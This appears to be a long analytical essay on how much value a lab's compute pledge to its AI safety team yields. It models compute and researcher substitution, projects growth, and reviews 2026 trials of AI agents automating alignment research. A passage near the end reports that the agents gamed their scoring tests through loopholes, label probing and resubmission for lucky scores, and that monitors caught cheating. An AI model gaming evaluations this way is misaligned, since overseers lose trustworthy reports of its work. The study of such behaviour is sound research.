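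A growing queue of unread results is better evidence, because it directly indicates a shortage of people. If a team completes 40 experiments a week and has time to study 25, the queue grows by 15 every week, and more compute would make it grow faster. Unread results don't indicate a shortage if nobody needs to read them, as with an automated search that reports only its best find, so the auditor should ask what the team meant to do with the results.

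When compute is scarce, staff who have designed experiments, written the code and obtained the data have to wait for chips. Managers refuse requests for compute, or the team shrinks its experiments until they no longer answer the original question. Kahn's sources described such refusals at OpenAI. If their account is accurate, more compute would have substantially increased the Superalignment team's output.

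Refused requests alone are weaker evidence of a compute shortage than they look. A team that doesn't pay for its compute has a reason to ask for more as long as another unit would do any good, and it might also ask for some to keep in reserve. In the example with *r* = −1, the team would still gain from an eleventh unit, though by less than 0.02. A list of delayed projects is more useful than a count of refusals, because the auditor can ask whether each project is waiting for chips, a particular person's time or an idea. If most are waiting for people, refusing the team more compute may have been reasonable.

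### When a low marginal product is still worth it

Suppose an audit finds that a team's marginal product of compute has fallen from 0.5 to 0.08. To judge whether the pledge is too large, the lab also needs to know what the same compute would achieve elsewhere and how much the additional safety research is worth.

Suppose a unit of compute is worth 1 in its next best use, still with *r* = −1. If a unit of safety research is worth 12.5, the team should get compute until the marginal product of compute falls to 0.08, because 0.08 × 12.5 = 1. That happens at 20 percent of the lab's compute. If a unit of safety research is worth 50, the team should get compute until the marginal product falls to 0.02, which happens at 9 units, or 45 percent of the lab's compute. The best share more than doubles because the team's results are worth more, even though the team and its diminishing returns are the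 same.

The value of using the compute elsewhere also changes with the share. A lab that moves the first few percent of its compute to safety can take it from its least promising capability experiments or its least valuable customers. As the share grows, the lab has to give up things it values more, so very large shares are harder to justify than the calculation suggests.

People will also disagree about the values. A lab counts the revenue it loses when it serves fewer customers, but if one of its models causes serious harm, other people bear much of it. The lab may therefore put the value of safety research at 12.5 when the public would put it at 50, so a share of 45 percent would look wasteful to the lab's managers and about right to everyone else. People will also disagree about taking compute from capability research, because this delays the next model, which hurts the lab but benefits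 people who want more time to prepare.

Finally, *S* measures research, and a unit of research can do a great deal for safety or nothing. An extra experiment that reveals a dangerous flaw before a model's release may justify a year of poorly used chips, but one that confirms a known flaw may be worth nothing if the lab has already decided to release the model.

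## Judging how far compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate *r* for AI labs and got two contradictory answers. The gap matters for pledges because it comes from an unsettled question, whether experiments have to grow as the largest models grow.

### Evidence from four labs

Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Each observation is one company in one year. They report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

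The method assumes that each lab buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff, and infers *r* from how far that mix shifts when their relative price changes. In the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. With *p* for the price of a unit of compute and *w* for average pay, the CES function gives

*a*(*S*/*C*)^(1−*r*) / *p* = (1 − *a*)(*S*/*H*)^(1−*r*) / *w*

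Output *S* cancels, which is convenient because nobody can measure it. Rearranging and taking logarithms leaves

ln(*C*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* by fitting this line to the data, with a separate constant for each company.

The quality of the data varies a lot. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Pay figures for DeepMind, and for three years of OpenAI, come from published accounts. For other pay figures, the two economists used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They took compute prices from cloud rental rates and had to guess which chips each lab was using.

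Research compute is the weakest data series. Each figure is a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute that a lab used to train its notable models. That ratio comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and it is applied to every lab in every year.

Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 (*r* = 0.61) when compute is the input. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for errors in the data. Even if the elasticity were two of the larger standard errors below the estimate, compute and staff would still be substitutes, and more compute would always help a team of fixed size.

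Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of compute. This adds the size of the lab's training runs to the equation, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so a team of fixed size would gain nothing from extra experiments. If the true elasticity were two of the larger standard errors above the estimate, it would be 0.74, and *r* would be about −0.36. Unlimited experiments could then raise the team's output at most sevenfold if both inputs have equal weight.

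### Why the same data give both answers

This could happen at a hypothetical lab that starts with 10 researchers, each paid 1, and buys 10 units of compute at 1 per unit. A frontier experiment takes 10 units, so the lab can run one. Some years later, pay is the same, but compute costs a tenth as much and a frontier experiment takes 1,000 units. The lab now has 20 researchers and buys 1,000 units for 100, so it can still run one frontier experiment.

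If we measure in units of compute, the price per unit has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and the amount per researcher has risen from 1 unit to 50. This more than proportional response implies an elasticity of 1.7, which makes compute and staff look like substitutes.

If compute is measured in frontier experiments, the price of an experiment has risen tenfold, from 10 to 100, while the number per researcher has only halved. The implied elasticity is therefore 0.3, and the inputs look like complements. Under both measures, the lab went from spending equal amounts on compute and staff to spending five times as much on compute. Whether that shift looks like a response to cheap chips or to expensive experiments depends on how compute is measured.

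Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first needs less data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should have changed the estimate only a little, and it changed the estimate enormously. In an earlier draft, they said they would choose the frontier version if they had to, but admitted that a second faulty model can be further from the truth than the first.

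The frontier version has its own serious weakness. The economists set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of full-size experiments a lab can run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit they report (98 percent of the variation explained) is less impressive than it looks.

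### Checks and objections

Most of the robustness checks give similar results. Dropping 2024, when AI may already have been helping with the research, gives estimates of 2.64 and −0.13. Using only DeepMind, which has the best pay data, gives 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate falls to 1.49 and its standard error doubles to 0.67, so the recent data alone aren't enough to show that compute and staff are substitutes.

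Adjusting for algorithmic progress weakens the paper's result more than Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental rates suggest. After a reader of the early draft pointed this out, one of the economists recalculated the result on the assumption that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months. The published paper includes what appears to be the same adjustment, which lowers the baseline elasticity to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call their adjusted results "qualitatively similar", but the elasticity has moved from above 1 to below it, which makes compute and staff weak complements (*r* = −0.12). An elasticity of 1 is still within the margin of error.

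Other readers questioned the data. By one calculation, the method implies that OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2024, when it actually spent at least $1 billion. If the method understated every year by the same factor, only the constant in the equation would change, but if that factor has grown over time, the elasticity is wrong too.

A more basic objection is that labs may not be choosing the cheapest mix. One reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, yet it spends more on chips. If the guess is right, the most likely explanation is that a lab can buy chips faster than it can recruit good people. Its compute per employee would then rise for reasons unrelated to how well compute replaces researchers.

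### The dispute over a bottleneck

Before these estimates existed, people were already arguing about *r* because of a different question, whether progress would explode if AI systems took over AI research. The supply of research labour could then explode while the supply of chips stayed about the same, so the answer depends on whether a shortage of compute would hold progress back.

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research, so it pointed to US manufacturing, where a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to *r* of roughly −0.4. If the two inputs have equal weights, increasing only one of them can then raise output to at most about 5.7 times its starting level.

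In Forethought's note, Tom Davidson thinks *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the starting output or more. His main reason is that the manufacturing figure implies that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers, working with today's chips, could speed up AI progress only about sixfold, which he finds implausible. He thinks they could do much better by designing sharper experiments, stopping failures early and running smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

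He also answers the frontier version of the argument. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it hasn't. This seems to me the best evidence against fixed proportions, though it doesn't rule out a milder shortage whose effects growing research staffs have offset.

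Davidson's argument is harder to apply to a pledge, which adds compute but not labour, because his reasons all concern how clever people can need less compute, not whether compute can replace people. The equivalent test for a pledge is whether a ten-person safety team with unlimited chips and no extra help could do more than six times as much useful work. Six seems optimistic for interpretability, where somebody has to make sense of the results, but it may be far too low for an automated search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The data from the four labs are more relevant here than Davidson's argument, since compute per employee rose over the period.

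### Whether the formula is the right one

Some of the disagreement may come from the CES function itself. A 2026 criticism is that the function is static. It describes what a given amount of compute and labour produces in one period, but not how discoveries in that period change the next. A low *r* would limit what a team can do with extra compute this year, but it wouldn't determine how far the team can get over ten years.

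The criticism implies that the ceiling can rise over time, though it doesn't provide a different value of *r*. Suppose *r* = −0.4 and a safety team spends part of its time building tools that make each member 20 percent more productive every year. The ceiling is proportional to effective headcount, so after four years it has roughly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.7 times the original output, with no new staff. Compute that seemed excessive in the first year could be useful in the fourth. An evaluator can still use the CES function for a year or two at a time, as long as they don't treat the ceiling as permanent.

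Recent work has not settled how far compute can replace researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Forethought, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and could get better at it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute for experiments is a strong complement to labour, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to later research.

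The table shows what the competing values imply for a team of fixed size, with equal weights on compute and staff. Each figure is a multiple of the team's starting output.

| Basis for the value | *r* | 4 times the compute | 10 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, input measured in compute | 0.61 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
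| Lower end of Davidson's range | −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| US manufacturing | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Strong complements | −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Four labs, input measured in frontier experiments | no lower limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the multiples apply to the number of experiments. If frontier runs grow as fast as the team's compute, that number doesn't increase.

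If a pledge quadruples a team's compute, the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI hardly matters, because one side's estimate is that output rises by a factor of 1.8 and the other's is about 2. The dispute becomes important only when compute per researcher grows a hundredfold or more.

The weight on compute, *a*, can matter as much as *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the Cobb-Douglas function as a baseline and sets *a* equal to compute's share of research spending, which it puts at about two thirds for frontier labs. Ten times the compute then gives a fixed team 4.6 times the output, compared with 3.2 times at equal weights. If *a* were only 0.2, the same increase would give 1.6 times the output.

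### Whether safety research is different

All these estimates are for research that makes AI more capable. Many safety researchers think their own work needs less compute, which would mean a lower *a*. Some of it is theory and needs almost none, and few safety experiments come close to the scale of training a frontier model.

In a 2025 online discussion, safety researchers estimated how much compute ten safety-minded people would get at a careless lab with about 1,000 researchers. A share proportional to the group's size would be 1 percent. One participant argued for 3 percent, because some of the group's requests would be so obviously reasonable that the lab would grant them. Another, who had worked at Google, lowered the figure to 0.3 percent but thought the group could still do useful work with it.

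The lower figure is partly a judgment about need, since the group would not be doing compute-heavy work, and partly a forecast of how little an uninterested lab would give. The two are easy to confuse. A small percentage can still be a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At a lab that size, 0.3 percent is 5,100 chips, or 510 for each of the ten.

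Interpretability is the main counterexample. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic reported extracting millions of features, the recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers, from Claude 3 Sonnet. These were a small subset of what the model had learned. Anthropic wrote that the computation needed to find all the features with the same method would "vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place".

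Taken literally, no pledge of 20 percent could meet that demand. But a team can have a use for compute without getting much from it, and the technical paper contains some evidence of this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features, and researchers still had to interpret them.

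Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the waste, so the ratio is not fixed. They also used an AI model to score how well their descriptions of selected features matched the text that activated them, which would have taken people a great deal of time. The dictionaries were still too large to inspect in full, and, as Anthropic acknowledged, researchers had yet to show that the features could make a model safer. Its statement is good evidence that interpretability can use enormous amounts of compute, but it gives little reason to think the last chip-hour would be worth much.

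None of this reveals *r*, because how much compute a team needs doesn't determine whether compute can replace its researchers. That probably depends on whether a computer can score the results. An automated search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can run unattended, because another model can check each attempt. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a theory of deception is correct, so extra runs can't replace the person thinking about it. Capability researchers can often measure success by a model's performance on a test, which suggests that *r* is lower for much of safety research than for AI research as a whole. This is an inference from the kind of work involved, and no measurement supports it yet.

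Safety experiments may also fall between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model. If a lab builds a model ten times larger and increases its training data in proportion, training takes roughly a hundred times the compute, but running the model on a given text takes only about ten times as much. A safety team whose compute also grew a hundredfold could therefore run about ten times as many tests on finished models, but it could run no more experiments than before if it had to train a frontier model for each one.

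Safety teams have published little about which resources they find scarce. Leike's 2024 complaint about compute remains unusually direct, and it came from a team that had reportedly received far less than OpenAI promised. In the 2025 discussion, several participants expected difficulty getting cooperation from other departments, which neither *C* nor *H* accounts for. They argued that almost any useful safety measure makes extra work for somebody else at the lab, and that safety staff would have to pester busy colleagues for information.

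The estimation method used for whole labs wouldn't work well for a safety team either. It assumes that whoever does the research chooses the mix of inputs, but a safety team usually gets the compute its managers allow. A team that spends 80 percent of its budget on staff may do so because people are more productive than chips, or only because the lab refused to give it more chips.

### Using a range

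Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *r* for safety research, so someone judging a pledge should do each calculation with several values and check whether the conclusion changes. Three reasonable choices are −1, 0 and 0.5. The value −1 is near the bottom of Forethought's range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates from elsewhere, and 0.5 is a little below the highest estimate for AI labs. Assuming that compute and researchers must be used in fixed proportions can serve as a worst case.

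In the earlier worked example, doubling the team's share from 5 to 10 percent raises its output by at least a third at each of these values, so the increase is worth having whoever is right, except in the worst case. Going from 20 to 50 percent adds only 14 percent at *r* = −1 but nearly doubles output at *r* = 0.5. A lab that pledges 50 percent is relying on a value of *r* that it doesn't know, and it should be able to explain why it expects the higher one.

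The labs could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI models. The same breakdown for safety teams would at least help to estimate *a*. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring how far compute limits progress by randomly assigning different compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they achieve. A lab could do this with its safety projects, but the budgets would have to differ severalfold for the results to distinguish between values of *r*.

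## Projecting the pledge's value as AI capabilities grow

A fixed-share pledge runs for several years, so its value depends on more than *r*. Compute may outgrow the safety team, frontier experiments may need more compute, and AI agents may take over some of the researchers' work. Putting growth rates into the CES function shows roughly how much each change matters.

The projections here use *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −1, the most cautious of the three values suggested above. The formula then simplifies to

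*S* = 2*CH*/(*C* + *H*)

and the marginal product of compute is 0.5(*S*/*C*)². Compute, headcount and output all equal 1 in year 0, so year 3 is three years after the pledge begins.

### How fast compute and safety teams have grown

OpenAI reports that its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI puts the growth in computing power higher, at about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

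The fourfold figure is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one method estimates OpenAI's compute from the company's power figures and gives 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, a factor of 4.5. Another method uses reported spending on cloud computing and gives 506,000 and 1.64 million, a factor of 3.2. Anthropic seems to have grown at least as fast, from about 209,000 H100 equivalents to more than a million over the same year, but the later figure depends largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

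Epoch AI expects the two companies' computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026. It doubts that they can sustain this, because the world's stock of AI chips only triples each year. If the two companies started with a fifth of that stock and quadrupled their computing power each year, they would be using about 80 percent of it within five years. Tripling each year therefore seems a reasonable assumption for a pledge that lasts several years, though it may be a little low for the first year.

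The data on safety staff are much worse. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time-equivalent technical staff across the field, while an earlier version of the same model had predicted 484 for 2025. The updated model implies growth of about 21 percent a year. Readers thought the analysis undercounted teams at the large labs, and it leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time.

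There is a headcount of safety staff at the labs themselves, but no growth rate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people at the leading labs work on safety. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes her column, she found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI. It is unclear whether the labs define safety work the same way.

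A lab that wanted a bigger safety team could probably expand it faster than the field as a whole has grown. OpenAI's total staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, or nearly 80 percent a year. The projections assume that the safety team grows 50 percent a year, which is a guess between the field's growth rate and OpenAI's. The results depend heavily on this guess.

### When compute outgrows the team

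In Gan's scenario, a constant 5 percent share of a lab's compute provides twice as much compute after six months. With the slower growth assumed here, the pledged compute triples each year and reaches 27 units in year 3, while headcount reaches 1.5³, or 3.375. Output is then 2 × 27 × 3.375 / 30.375 = 6.0. At that headcount, output can't exceed twice the headcount, or 6.75, however much compute is pledged.

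| Year | Compute | Headcount | Output | Ceiling | Marginal product of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.375 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 0.025 |

Compute per researcher doubles every year, and by year 3 the marginal product of compute is a twentieth of its initial value. Output still grows sixfold, but hiring accounts for an increasing share of the growth. Between years 2 and 3, tripling compute without hiring anyone would raise output from 3.6 to 4.2, while hiring as planned without adding compute would raise it to 4.9.

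For the same reason, the hiring assumption matters far more than the compute assumption. If compute quadrupled each year instead of tripling, year-3 output would be 6.4 instead of 6.0. If the team grew by only 21 percent a year, which is the field's growth rate, year-3 output would be 3.3.

The fall in the marginal product looks less dramatic when measured per percentage point of the lab's compute, the unit in which a fixed-share pledge is defined. If the pledge is 5 percent, raising it to 6 percent in year 0 supplies 0.2 more units of compute and adds 0.09 to output. In year 3, the same increase supplies 5.4 units and adds 0.11. An extra point therefore adds slightly more research in year 3 than in year 0, even though each chip-hour adds far less. Relative to the team's existing output, the gain falls from 9 percent to 2 percent.

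### When experiments become more expensive

The projection so far assumes that a unit of compute supports the same amount of experimental work every year, which is unlikely for frontier experiments. Epoch AI notes that the compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's total compute, although data on the leading companies' models have been scarce since early 2025. If a safety experiment requires training a model of that size, the compute it needs grows at the same rate.

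The formula can account for the rising compute needs of frontier experiments if *C* is the number of those experiments the pledged compute can run. If both the pledged compute and the compute needed per experiment triple each year, the lab can run the same number of experiments under the pledge in year 3 as in year 0. The formula then gives 2 × 1 × 3.375 / 4.375 = 1.54. The team has more than tripled and its compute has grown 27-fold, but its output is only about 54% higher than at the start. Even with unlimited staff, output could not exceed twice its starting level.

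Compute is now the scarce input again. Doubling the pledge in year 3 would raise output by 63 percent, compared with 6 percent if the compute needed per experiment had stayed constant. The marginal product of one unit of compute is still low, at 0.044, because each experiment now needs 27 units.

A fixed amount of compute would do much worse than a fixed share. If a lab promised 1 unit a year, as it might under a pledge based on compute "secured to date", the team would have enough compute for a twenty-seventh of a frontier experiment in year 3, and output would drop to 0.07. The share keeps up with the compute each experiment needs only because both grow with the lab's scale.

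Which input becomes scarce depends on whether the number of experiments the pledge can support grows faster than the team. That number's yearly growth factor is the growth factor of the pledged compute divided by that of the compute needed per experiment. If the pledged compute triples each year and the compute needed per experiment doubles, the team can run 1.5 times as many experiments as the year before. This matches a team that grows by half each year, so the balance between experiments and people stays the same and year-3 output is 3.4. People become scarce if the compute needed per experiment grows more slowly than this, and compute becomes scarce if it grows faster. If the pledged compute quadruples each year and the compute needed per experiment grows fivefold, both within the range of Epoch AI's figures, the number of experiments would halve by year 3 and output would fall to 0.89,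 below its starting level.

But most safety teams don't train a frontier model for each experiment. If the compute needed for training triples each year, the compute needed to run a test on a finished model grows by a factor of only about 1.73 (the square root of three), and by year 3 the pledge covers 5.2 times as many tests as at the start. Output is then 4.1. Where a team falls between 1.54 and 6.0 depends on what it studies and on whether small models can stand in for large ones. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether they can.

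### When compute can do researchers' work

An AI researcher here means an AI agent that does research, so running one converts compute into labour. Let *b* be the units of headcount that one unit of compute can replace. If a lab spends *x* units of its pledged compute on AI researchers, it has *E* = *C* − *x* left for experiments and total research labour of *L* = *H* + *bx*. Its output is then 2*EL*/(*E* + *L*). Assume for now that the compute needed for each experiment stays constant.

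It takes only a few steps to work out when AI researchers are worth running:

1. Taking a small amount of compute away from experiments reduces output at the rate 0.5(*S*/*E*)² per unit, which is the marginal product of compute in experiments.
2. The formula treats labour in the same way, so a unit of labour adds 0.5(*S*/*L*)². A unit of compute supplies *b* units of labour and therefore adds *b* × 0.5(*S*/*L*)².
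3. Before the lab runs any AI researchers, *E* = *C* and *L* = *H*. The gain is larger than the loss if *b* is greater than (*H*/*C*)².

The threshold (*H*/*C*)² falls from 1 in year 0 to 0.25 in year 1, 0.06 in year 2 and (3.375/27)² = 1/64, or about 0.016, in year 3. By then the switch is worthwhile even if it takes 64 units of compute to replace one unit of headcount. AI researchers don't have to improve for the switch to become worthwhile, because people become scarcer relative to compute every year.

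Now suppose that *b* = 0.2, so that five units of compute do the work of one unit of headcount. The lab should move compute to AI researchers until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *L* = √*b* × *E*. In year 3 that means

3.375 + 0.2*x* = 0.447(27 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 13.4, or about half of the pledged compute. The other 13.6 units go to experiments. Total labour is 6.1 units, of which people supply a little over half. Output rises from 6.0 to 8.4, and the marginal product of compute rises from 0.025 to 0.19.

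Beyond this point the marginal product stops falling, because the lab can divide additional compute so that labour and experiments stay in the same ratio. Each new unit keeps adding 0.19, and output no longer has a ceiling. At the same growth rates, the team would produce 20.3 by year 4 with AI researchers and 9.5 without them.

AI can also raise output by making human staff more productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 survey that asked 130 employees on the company's research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, although Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If AI tools only doubled what each safety researcher could do by year 3, and used little compute, output would be 10.8 without any autonomous AI researchers.

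### What AI researchers have achieved so far

Whether *b* is anywhere near 0.2 is an empirical question, and two experiments by Anthropic and its research fellows in 2026 bear on it.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles supervising AI systems smarter than people (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A weak model labels examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents try to get the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels, which would earn a score of 1. A score of 0 means it does no better than the weak model.

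Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours. They proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the compute for their experiments.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so some of their improvement may come from fitting the test. The two efforts look similar in cost, though, because $18,000 would buy 120 hours of a person's work at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid outside researchers in its second experiment.

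The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The agents had developed their ideas on models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, and they suspect that they applied it badly.

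In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents a more varied task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, and assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. The agents read the literature and devised ways to train the behaviour out of small open models. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents had up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests and rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

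According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For all ten behaviours, their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They contributed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers, unlike the agents, couldn't test and revise their ideas. They also note that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals.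 The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best of those six.

A further trial came closer to a lab's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, using an early version that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on automated audits of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent was working to improve the model's score on those same audits, so this doesn't mean that the model was nearly as safe overall as the released one.

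To turn these results into a value of *b*, we need to know how much compute a unit represents. Suppose each researcher starts with ten H100s at roughly $2 an hour each, so one unit of compute per unit of headcount means $20 of chip time per hour of work. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip for its experiments. If ten agent-hours replace one hour of a researcher's time, replacing that hour costs $40 and *b* is $20/$40, or 0.5. The year-3 threshold of 0.016 corresponds to a cost of $1,280, or 320 agent-hours for each human hour. On tasks like those in the two experiments, agents almost certainly need fewer hours than that.

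### The work that remains for people

Both experiments involved tasks with a clear score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose an April problem that was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no test for it, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. For work on such failures, *b* may be close to zero, however little the agents cost.

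People had to choose the problems, build the tests and check what the agents did. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model give that answer without learning from its teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Other agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen these loopholes, and after they fixed them, the agents found others. In August, a monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

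If people have to check the agents' work, output again has the kind of ceiling that AI researchers seemed to remove. Suppose a person spends half an hour checking for every hour of human work the agents replace. With *b* = 0.2, year-3 output is then 7.0 instead of 8.4. As compute grows, the staff eventually spend all their time checking, and output can't pass 13.5, which is twice the old ceiling. If checking takes six minutes for each hour replaced, the ceiling is 67.5. If it takes a full hour, the agents save no time and the ceiling stays at 6.75. Headcount therefore still limits what the pledge can achieve, but the limit is higher if people can tell good research from bad more quickly.

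For now, checking the agents' solutions seems quick on this kind of problem. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They expect verification to get harder if the agents begin to produce ideas that people can't follow. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think safety research will speed up less than capability research: safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour.

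There is less evidence on whether AI systems can choose research questions. Anthropic took 129 moments in its employees' work where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model judged that Anthropic's best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and that its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The comparison favors the models because it includes only cases where the researcher had chosen badly. Picking the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than deciding what a safety team should study.

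### When several of these changes happen together

AI researchers help most when people are scarce, so they help less if experiments need more compute. The derivation above assumed that a unit of compute always supports the same amount of experimental work. If experiments need *q* times as much compute as in year 0, the threshold for *b* becomes *q*(*H*/*C*)². When the compute needed for a frontier experiment triples each year, *q* is 27 in year 3 and the threshold rises from 0.016 to 0.42. At *b* = 0.2, the lab should then put all its pledged compute into experiments and run no AI researchers.

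The table compares year-3 results for a team whose compute has tripled each year and whose headcount has grown by half. The last column gives the percentage rise in output if the lab adds 1 percent to the team's compute.

| Cost of experiments | AI researchers | Output | Marginal product of compute | Gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | 6.0 | 0.025 | 0.11% |
| Constant | *b* = 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.19 | 0.62% |
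| Grows 1.73-fold a year (tests on finished models) | none | 4.1 | 0.060 | 0.39% |
| Grows 1.73-fold a year | *b* = 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.098 | 0.62% |
| Triples each year (frontier training) | none | 1.54 | 0.044 | 0.77% |
| Triples each year | *b* = 0.2, but not worth running | 1.54 | 0.044 | 0.77% |

Better AI researchers would not change the last row much. With *b* = 1, output would be 1.58, and with unlimited free labour it would be 2. They could raise output more by finding ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments. If the compute needed per experiment only doubled each year, output would be at least 3.4.

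The experiments of 2026 don't show whether AI researchers can do this, because each one needed little compute from the start. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour on one chip. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and testing a fix for them could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research would then progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

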